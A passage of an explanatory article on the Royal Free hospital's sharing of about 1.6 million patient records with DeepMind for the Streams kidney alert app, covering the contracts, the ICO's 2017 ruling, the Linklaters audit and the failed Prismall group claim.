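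On 29 April *New Scientist* published the agreement, revealing the five years of records, the range of data and the purposes beyond AKI. On 2 May MedCity News carried a Google spokesperson's reply that DeepMind had made "all this public" on its website two months earlier. "There isn't anything additional revealed in the data sharing agreement," the spokesperson said. DeepMind had already disclosed the app's existence and the hospital's involvement, but not the scale of the data or the wider purposes. Google also insisted that it was only building a kidney app and would not use everything the agreement allowed.

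A Royal Free spokesperson wrongly told The Independent that "absolutely no patient-identifiable data" went to DeepMind, on the grounds that the app's information was encrypted until it returned to the clinician's device. Encryption stops outsiders from reading data, but anyone with the key can still see whose data they are. The trust confirmed in a letter in July that DeepMind's system decrypted the data on its servers to generate alerts. By then the trust had corrected its public statement, according to KirCCS, a cyber security research centre at the University of Kent. KirCCS thought the error had started an irrelevant argument about encryption and anonymisation.

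Press reports added to the confusion. The BBC reported in its headline that Google had received the records "for research", but in the article that no AI would be involved. Silicon UK reported that Google would use the data to train tools to spot patterns. On 4 May, the day the story reached the front page of the *Daily Mail*, Montgomery said on the radio that the project was direct care, not research. The Royal Free published questions and answers that month and drew attention to patients' right to opt out, but by then DeepMind had held their data for more than five months.

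### The November 2016 agreements

On 10 November 2016 the Royal Free ended its agreement with Google UK Limited by letter and signed two new contracts with DeepMind itself: a services agreement for the technology and an information processing agreement for the data. The table compares the old and new arrangements.

| | 2015 agreement | November 2016 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| **Company** | Google UK Limited | DeepMind |
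| **Purpose** | AKI alerts, and analytics and decision support for other conditions | Specified services through Streams, with planned extensions beyond AKI |
| **Records** | About 1.6 million | About 2 million |
| **Planned end** | September 2017 | 2021 |
| **Publication** | *New Scientist*, after seven months | DeepMind, after 12 days, with some redactions |
| **Information for patients** | None before the transfer | Leaflets, posters and web pages |

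In its media briefing, the trust acknowledged that the data were "broadly the same". A small addition helped identify dialysis patients, who had been causing false alerts. According to the briefing, DeepMind could use the records only to send them to a nurse or doctor at the right time. The purpose was clearer but still not limited to kidneys, as Digital Health's *Google DeepMind and Royal Free in five-year deal* (2016) reported. DeepMind also planned to let other developers build on the system, and DeepMind (2016) mentioned that the first AI tools might follow.

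Phil Booth, medConfidential's coordinator, objected that Google would still receive data on everyone who had attended in the past five years, including people who might never return. He added in medConfidential's *Deepmind try again* (2016) that monthly updates could leave a patient's history up to a month out of date, making it unreliable for the doctor as well as intrusive for everyone else. The National Data Guardian had proposed in October that the trust consider taking the data back and suspending the monthly updates, since no one was yet using Streams for care. The new contracts instead let DeepMind keep the data for up to five more years.

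Oversight did become stricter. DeepMind now logged every access to patient data, and both the Royal Free and the independent reviewers could inspect the logs. DeepMind also promised a new audit system that would let the trust continually check who had looked at a record, when and why. A second privacy assessment, Royal Free London's *Streams Project Privacy Impact Assessment* (2016), recorded that DeepMind Health's network was not connected to Google's corporate network. Unlike the first assessment, it mentioned the old blood tests, which the trust kept as a baseline in case those patients came into hospital later. It also included a list of people who had refused to share their data with DeepMind. But the trust had again agreed the terms before finishing the assessment, which it dated 17 November, a week after signing the new contracts.

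To inform patients, the trust put posters in busy parts of its hospitals and banners in the main reception areas. It was also preparing an animated film, according to Royal Free London's letter of 25 November 2016 to the National Data Guardian, *Request for Information*. These measures would reach people who came to the hospitals or visited the website, but were less likely to reach someone who had last attended in 2011 and whose records DeepMind also held.

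DeepMind (2017) later accepted part of the criticism, writing that the 2015 agreement "could have been much more detailed about the specific project underway" and calling its replacement far more comprehensive. The following year, a legal audit for the trust still recommended that DeepMind take on an explicit duty to warn the Royal Free if the trust's instructions seemed to break data protection law, as DeepMind (2018) reported. The audit also advised the trust to end the January 2016 memorandum of understanding.

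### Google Health and the end of Streams

medConfidential called the November 2018 decision to move Streams and its team to Google Health a broken promise, since DeepMind had always presented itself as independent of Google. The Royal Free replied that it still controlled the data and that "nothing will change without our consent", as Digital Health's *Royal Free* (2018) reported. The existing contracts stayed in force until September 2019, when the trust replaced them with new ones with Google Health UK, according to Royal Free London's *Statement re DeepMind data processing agreement*. The company that had signed the 2015 agreement and the one that now ran the app were therefore both openly part of Google.

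Google announced in August 2021 that it was closing its health division, which affected Streams, according to a chronology by medConfidential (2018, updated since). The 2016 contracts required DeepMind to return or destroy the data by 2021 unless the parties extended the contracts, but the trust replaced them in 2019. It is unclear exactly when the Royal Free stopped using Streams or what Google eventually did with the records.

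## Was it lawful to share every patient's record?

The Information Commissioner (ICO) ruled on 3 July 2017 that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act 1998 when it gave DeepMind about 1.6 million patients' records to test Streams. The campaign group medConfidential had complained in June 2016, according to its *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* (2017). The ruling covered the tests of 2015 and 2016 and left open whether DeepMind could hold every patient's record once doctors were using the app on the wards.

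### Was testing the app direct care?

Royal Free London had not asked patients for permission. It relied on their implied consent, which is only valid for direct care. In a letter to the National Data Guardian on 1 July 2016, the trust argued that Streams counted as direct care because clinicians would use it to treat individual patients, unlike a system that searches a whole population for trends. The trust added that testing on live data was normal practice, and a safety requirement for any new hospital IT system that staff would rely on.

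In the same letter, the trust confirmed that nobody was using Streams for care yet. Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, based her objection on this. She told the ICO in October that if clinicians had not used the app to treat anyone, implied consent for direct care could not justify sharing the data. In December she argued more generally, in a letter to the trust titled *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016), that work to develop new technology "cannot be regarded as direct care", even if the finished product will provide it.

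Caldicott repeated this view in a February 2017 letter, which Sky News revealed in May, according to Digital Health. By then the trust was arguing that the tests might have helped some patients. Caldicott thought any such help was "limited and secondary to the purpose of the data transfer", as quoted in National Health Executive's *Patient data shared with Google on inappropriate legal basis, says NDG*. She also thought patients would not reasonably have expected the trust to share their records for this purpose. David Myers, a kidney patient and a governor of the trust, however, said in a Royal Free London statement that he would expect the hospital to test any new service thoroughly before using it. Most patients would probably agree with him, but that doesn't mean they would expect a technology company to receive their records for testing.

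Powles and Hodson also disputed the direct care argument on the grounds that DeepMind could not have a direct care relationship with every patient in the data, since some had never had a blood test and others had died. DeepMind complained to the journal that had published their paper, and the editor printed the whole complaint, including its list of 37 alleged errors, in *Editorial DeepMind* (Kun, 2018). The complaint's signatories included King, Hugh Montgomery and Rosalind Raine. Montgomery and Raine advised DeepMind Health and worked on the evaluation of Streams.

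DeepMind replied that direct care relationships exist between clinicians and patients, and that a hospital's software supplier does not need one. This is a fair correction, but the trust still needed a legal basis for using the records in tests. DeepMind also said it had developed the product with simulated data. Yet the Royal Free had said the tests on real data focused on "refining the design and functionality" of the app, which sounds like development. Powles and Hodson answered that an activity does not become direct care just because clinicians say it is.

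The ICO agreed with Caldicott and rejected the direct care argument, as National Law Review's *ICO Rules UK Hospital-DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply* (2017) reported. The ICO had asked for her opinion because data protection law requires an organisation to respect any duty of confidence it owes.

### Did DeepMind need everyone's history?

The trust argued mainly that sending the full history was safer, because a doctor using Streams might make an avoidable mistake if part of a patient's record was missing. It also said that it could not have provided the app's features by processing data in the existing NHS systems, so Streams needed its own store. Most records would sit unused at any moment, as they do in any hospital system, and clinicians would see only the records of patients they were treating.

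The trust said that AKI affects more than one in six inpatients. Powles and Hodson pointed out that as many as five in six might therefore never need the app. They argued that if the possibility of future illness justified sharing a patient's record, DeepMind could hold the records of everyone in the NHS. They proposed that Streams fetch a patient's history only after that patient had the creatinine test on which the alerts depend.

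DeepMind answered that no hospital can know in advance which patients will return or what information will matter when they do. A healthy 25-year-old can develop AKI after appendicitis. Broken bones, which the critics had cited as irrelevant data, can also be relevant, because about a quarter of elderly people with a hip fracture develop AKI. DeepMind compared Streams to a GP surgery that keeps all its patients' records, including those of healthy patients, on a commercial company's software. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the surgery's software holds the main record that its doctors work from, whereas DeepMind held an extra copy for an app that nobody was yet using for care.

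DeepMind called the proposal to wait for a blood test clinically unsafe because, it said, kidney specialists wanted five years of context for all patients, including those who had never had a creatinine test. But Streams had nothing to report about a patient's kidneys until a result arrived, and it could in principle have requested the history then. A stronger objection would have been that the hospital's computers could not supply old records quickly or reliably enough. Powles and Hodson anticipated this and said only that the systems "ought to" be able to do so. Neither side offered evidence of the systems' speed, which mattered most to the safety argument.

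The later evaluation's weekly count of confirmed AKI episodes comes to roughly 2,700 a year, while DeepMind held records of about 1.6 million people. The comparison is rough, since the software also had to check many patients who turned out not to have AKI.

According to Inside Privacy, the ICO found that providing 1.6 million records was potentially excessive and that the trust had failed to show it was necessary and proportionate. The burden of proof was on the hospital, and the ICO did not work out how many records would have been enough. In *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*, published the same day, the ICO warned other hospitals that being able to process large amounts of data in the cloud does not mean they always should.

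### Was DeepMind only a processor?

Whether DeepMind was a controller or a processor decided who was legally responsible, because the Data Protection Act 1998 required only controllers to follow the data protection principles. If DeepMind had been a joint controller, the ICO could have taken action against it as well as the Royal Free.

Powles and Hodson thought DeepMind was arguably a data controller. They said a contract cannot make a company a processor if the company makes the decisions in practice, and DeepMind was storing, structuring and testing the data with expertise that the trust lacked. They cited an example from the ICO's guidance, in which a car rental firm hires a tracking company to help recover its cars. The rental firm sets the overall purpose, but the tracking company uses its own secret methods to decide what data to collect and how to analyse them. The ICO thought this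 made the tracking company more than a processor.

DeepMind cited the same guidance in its defence. Under the guidance, only a controller can decide matters such as what data to collect, about whom, for what purpose and for how long, but a processor may choose the IT systems and the methods of storage and security. DeepMind said the Royal Free had made all the decisions reserved for a controller. It also quoted a clause in the 2015 agreement under which the processor would act on the controller's instructions and use the data only to provide the agreed services. Powles and Hodson had wrongly claimed there was no written evidence of such a limit. But the clause was a weak limit in practice, because the agreement defined the services so broadly.

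Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, accepted DeepMind's position. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, she told the trust that the relationship was "one of a data controller to a data processor" and that the Royal Free had kept its responsibilities as controller throughout. Powles and Hodson complained that she had adopted DeepMind's description of itself without giving evidence for it. Their criticism of her reasoning may be fair, but her conclusion explains why she addressed the decision only to the trust.

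### The ICO's decision

Denham's letter to the trust identified breaches of four of the Act's eight principles:

| Principle | What the ICO found |
|---|---|
| **First:** fair and lawful processing | The trust had no valid legal basis for the tests and had not told patients enough. Someone who had attended A&E would not have expected a third party to have their data for testing an app. |
| **Third:** data must be adequate, relevant and not excessive | The trust had not shown that it needed to provide 1.6 million records. |
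| **Sixth:** respect for people's legal rights | Patients who did not know about the transfer could not use their right to object to it. |
| **Seventh:** security, including proper contracts with processors | The 2015 agreement did not go far enough to ensure that the processing complied with the Act. |

The ICO asked the trust to sign an *undertaking*, a formal promise to make specified changes. The trust had to establish a proper legal basis for the project and any future trials, explain how it would meet its duty of confidence in those trials, complete a privacy impact assessment, and commission an outside audit (IAPP, 2017). It could keep using Streams in the meantime.

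The Royal Free did not have to pay a fine, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK*. The Act allowed fines of up to £500,000, but only for serious breaches of a kind likely to cause substantial damage or distress. The law firm Mishcon de Reya titled its 2017 article on the case *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine*. The lack of a fine did not mean that the ICO considered the breaches technicalities. Denham said that innovation did not have to erode "fundamental privacy rights", as quoted in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017).

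The trust accepted the findings. DeepMind, which had not been found in breach of anything, published its own admission of mistakes the same day. It wrote that it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules on patient data, as well as people's fears about a well-known technology company working in health. It said it had concentrated on what doctors and nurses wanted and had not thought enough about being accountable to patients and the public. "We got that wrong, and need to do better," the company said. It also said it had been a mistake not to publicise the work when it began in 2015. It did not say that it had broken the law or held too much data.

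### What the Linklaters audit examined

The Royal Free commissioned the audit from the law firm Linklaters and published it in June 2018. In *Digital health and medical confidentiality* (2018), Linklaters summarised its conclusion in the present tense: the trust's use of Streams "is lawful and complies with data protection laws", with some room for improvement. According to the Royal Free, the auditors found that DeepMind used patient information only to provide Streams and only under the trust's direction. The trust said they also found no AI in the app and nothing that cast doubt on the security of the data.

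That conclusion does not show that the original transfer was lawful. King (2018), in *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams*, explained that the undertaking called for an audit of the *current* arrangements. By 2018, clinicians were using Streams on the wards under the new contracts of November 2016. The audit also raised compliance issues with these arrangements, which Steve Wood, the deputy commissioner, told the trust to deal with "swiftly and robustly", according to IAPP's *NHS releases audit on use of Streams app*.

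The misunderstanding is easy to make because Linklaters also discussed testing. It argued that testing Streams could count as providing care, since the only purpose was to eventually use the app for patients. Caldicott had already rejected this argument, and the ICO had declined to accept it. Linklaters supported it with a theory that a disclosure breaches confidentiality if it would trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional.

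Denham (2018), in *Common law duty of confidentiality*, asked Caldicott what she thought of this, and said she knew of no guidance that told hospitals how to respect confidentiality when they introduced technologies like Streams. In her reply, the National Data Guardian (2018) called her disagreement "fundamental". Linklaters had relied largely on *Source Informatics*, a case about anonymised information decided before the Human Rights Act 1998 came into force. She argued that in more recent cases the courts had moved towards asking what the patient would reasonably expect. She also rejected the auditors' view that a breach of confidence requires some harm beyond the intrusion itself.

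Caldicott acknowledged that only the courts could rule on the common law. But her reading fits how implied consent is supposed to work, since a doctor feeling comfortable with something doesn't mean the patient has agreed to it.

### Doubts about live use, and the end of the case

Even after Streams launched, the ICO had doubts about whether implied consent covered it. In October 2017 Victoria Cetinkaya, an ICO policy officer, asked Caldicott's office for advice, in emails later released by the National Data Guardian. She wrote that implied consent was meant to support decisions about an individual's care, but most of the million-plus people in Streams would never have a decision made about them because of it. In her 2018 letter, Caldicott likewise questioned the use of so much information about so many people for the benefit of relatively few, though she did not dispute that the app was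 useful.

The two offices were still discussing this in February 2019. Cetinkaya asked about *risk stratification*, in which health organisations search a whole population's records for people at high risk and offer them care. Caldicott's office answered that these organisations should assess whether the processing was necessary and proportionate, and whether they could leave out patients with a minimal chance of being selected. If the same reasoning applied to Streams, the trust would have had to consider removing many of the records.

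The ICO closed the case in July 2019 without requiring the trust to do so. It was satisfied that the Royal Free had done everything it had promised and, the trust reported, had "no further outstanding concerns" about the "current processing" of data in the app. The ICO did not withdraw its findings about 2015 and 2016. The following month, in *Data driven innovation and meeting patients' reasonable expectations about data use*, Caldicott called the purpose of the transfer "very well-intentioned" but repeated that its legal basis was not appropriate. She hoped other hospitals would treat the case as "a cautionary tale".

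### The group claim against Google and DeepMind

Andrew Prismall, a Royal Free patient, sued Google UK Limited and DeepMind, but not the trust, in 2022 on behalf of about 1.6 million people. He sought damages for *misuse of private information*, a civil wrong separate from a breach of data protection law. A claimant must first show a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information. The High Court judge noted in *Prismall v Google* (2023) that the claim covered the transfer and use of the data before the app went live, but not the treatment of patients from February 2017.

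Prismall brought a *representative action*, in which one person sues for everyone who has the "same interest". The others do not have to sign up, or even know about it. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the Supreme Court had blocked a similar claim under the Data Protection Act, partly because each person would have needed to prove their own damage or distress. Prismall tried to avoid this problem by asking for the same minimum sum for each person, based on the harm to the person with the weakest claim. Taylor Wessing (2025) called this person the "lowest common denominator" claimant.

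This approach allowed the case to be brought for the whole group, but it also made the case very weak. Some patients' records would have mentioned HIV or an abortion, but the court had to ignore those details and imagine a claimant whose record contained almost nothing sensitive, such as a man who went to A&E once with a sprained wrist and then posted about it online. In May 2023 Mrs Justice Heather Williams decided that such a claimant had no realistic prospect of establishing a reasonable expectation of privacy, because the information was trivial or already public. Because the group's claim depended on the weakest individual claim, she struck it out before trial.

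Three Court of Appeal judges dismissed Prismall's appeal on 11 December 2024 (*Prismall v Google UK Ltd*, 2024). According to Evans's *Representative actions for mis-use of private information* (2024), they said a representative claim for misuse of private information is "always going to be very difficult to bring". If lawyers include the details that make some patients' cases strong, the group's members no longer share the same interest, but without them there may be too little left to justify damages for anyone.

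The judgments do not show that the transfer was lawful, because the courts did not decide whether the Royal Free had a legal basis for sharing the records. They also did not decide whether a patient with a sensitive history could have won alone. The judgments do not contradict the ICO, which had asked whether patients would have expected the trust to use their data in this way, because a patient may be surprised to learn that a company has the record of his sprained wrist and still have no claim for damages. After the first judgment, lawyers told the Law Gazette that the ruling applied only to this one, highly speculative claim.

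The second judgment probably has wider consequences. In *End of the road for representative information law claims* (2025), barristers at 5 Essex Chambers wrote that it was likely to end representative claims of this kind. There is no sign that Prismall took the case further. As of January 2026, the case history in ICLR's *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* listed no decision after the Court of Appeal's.
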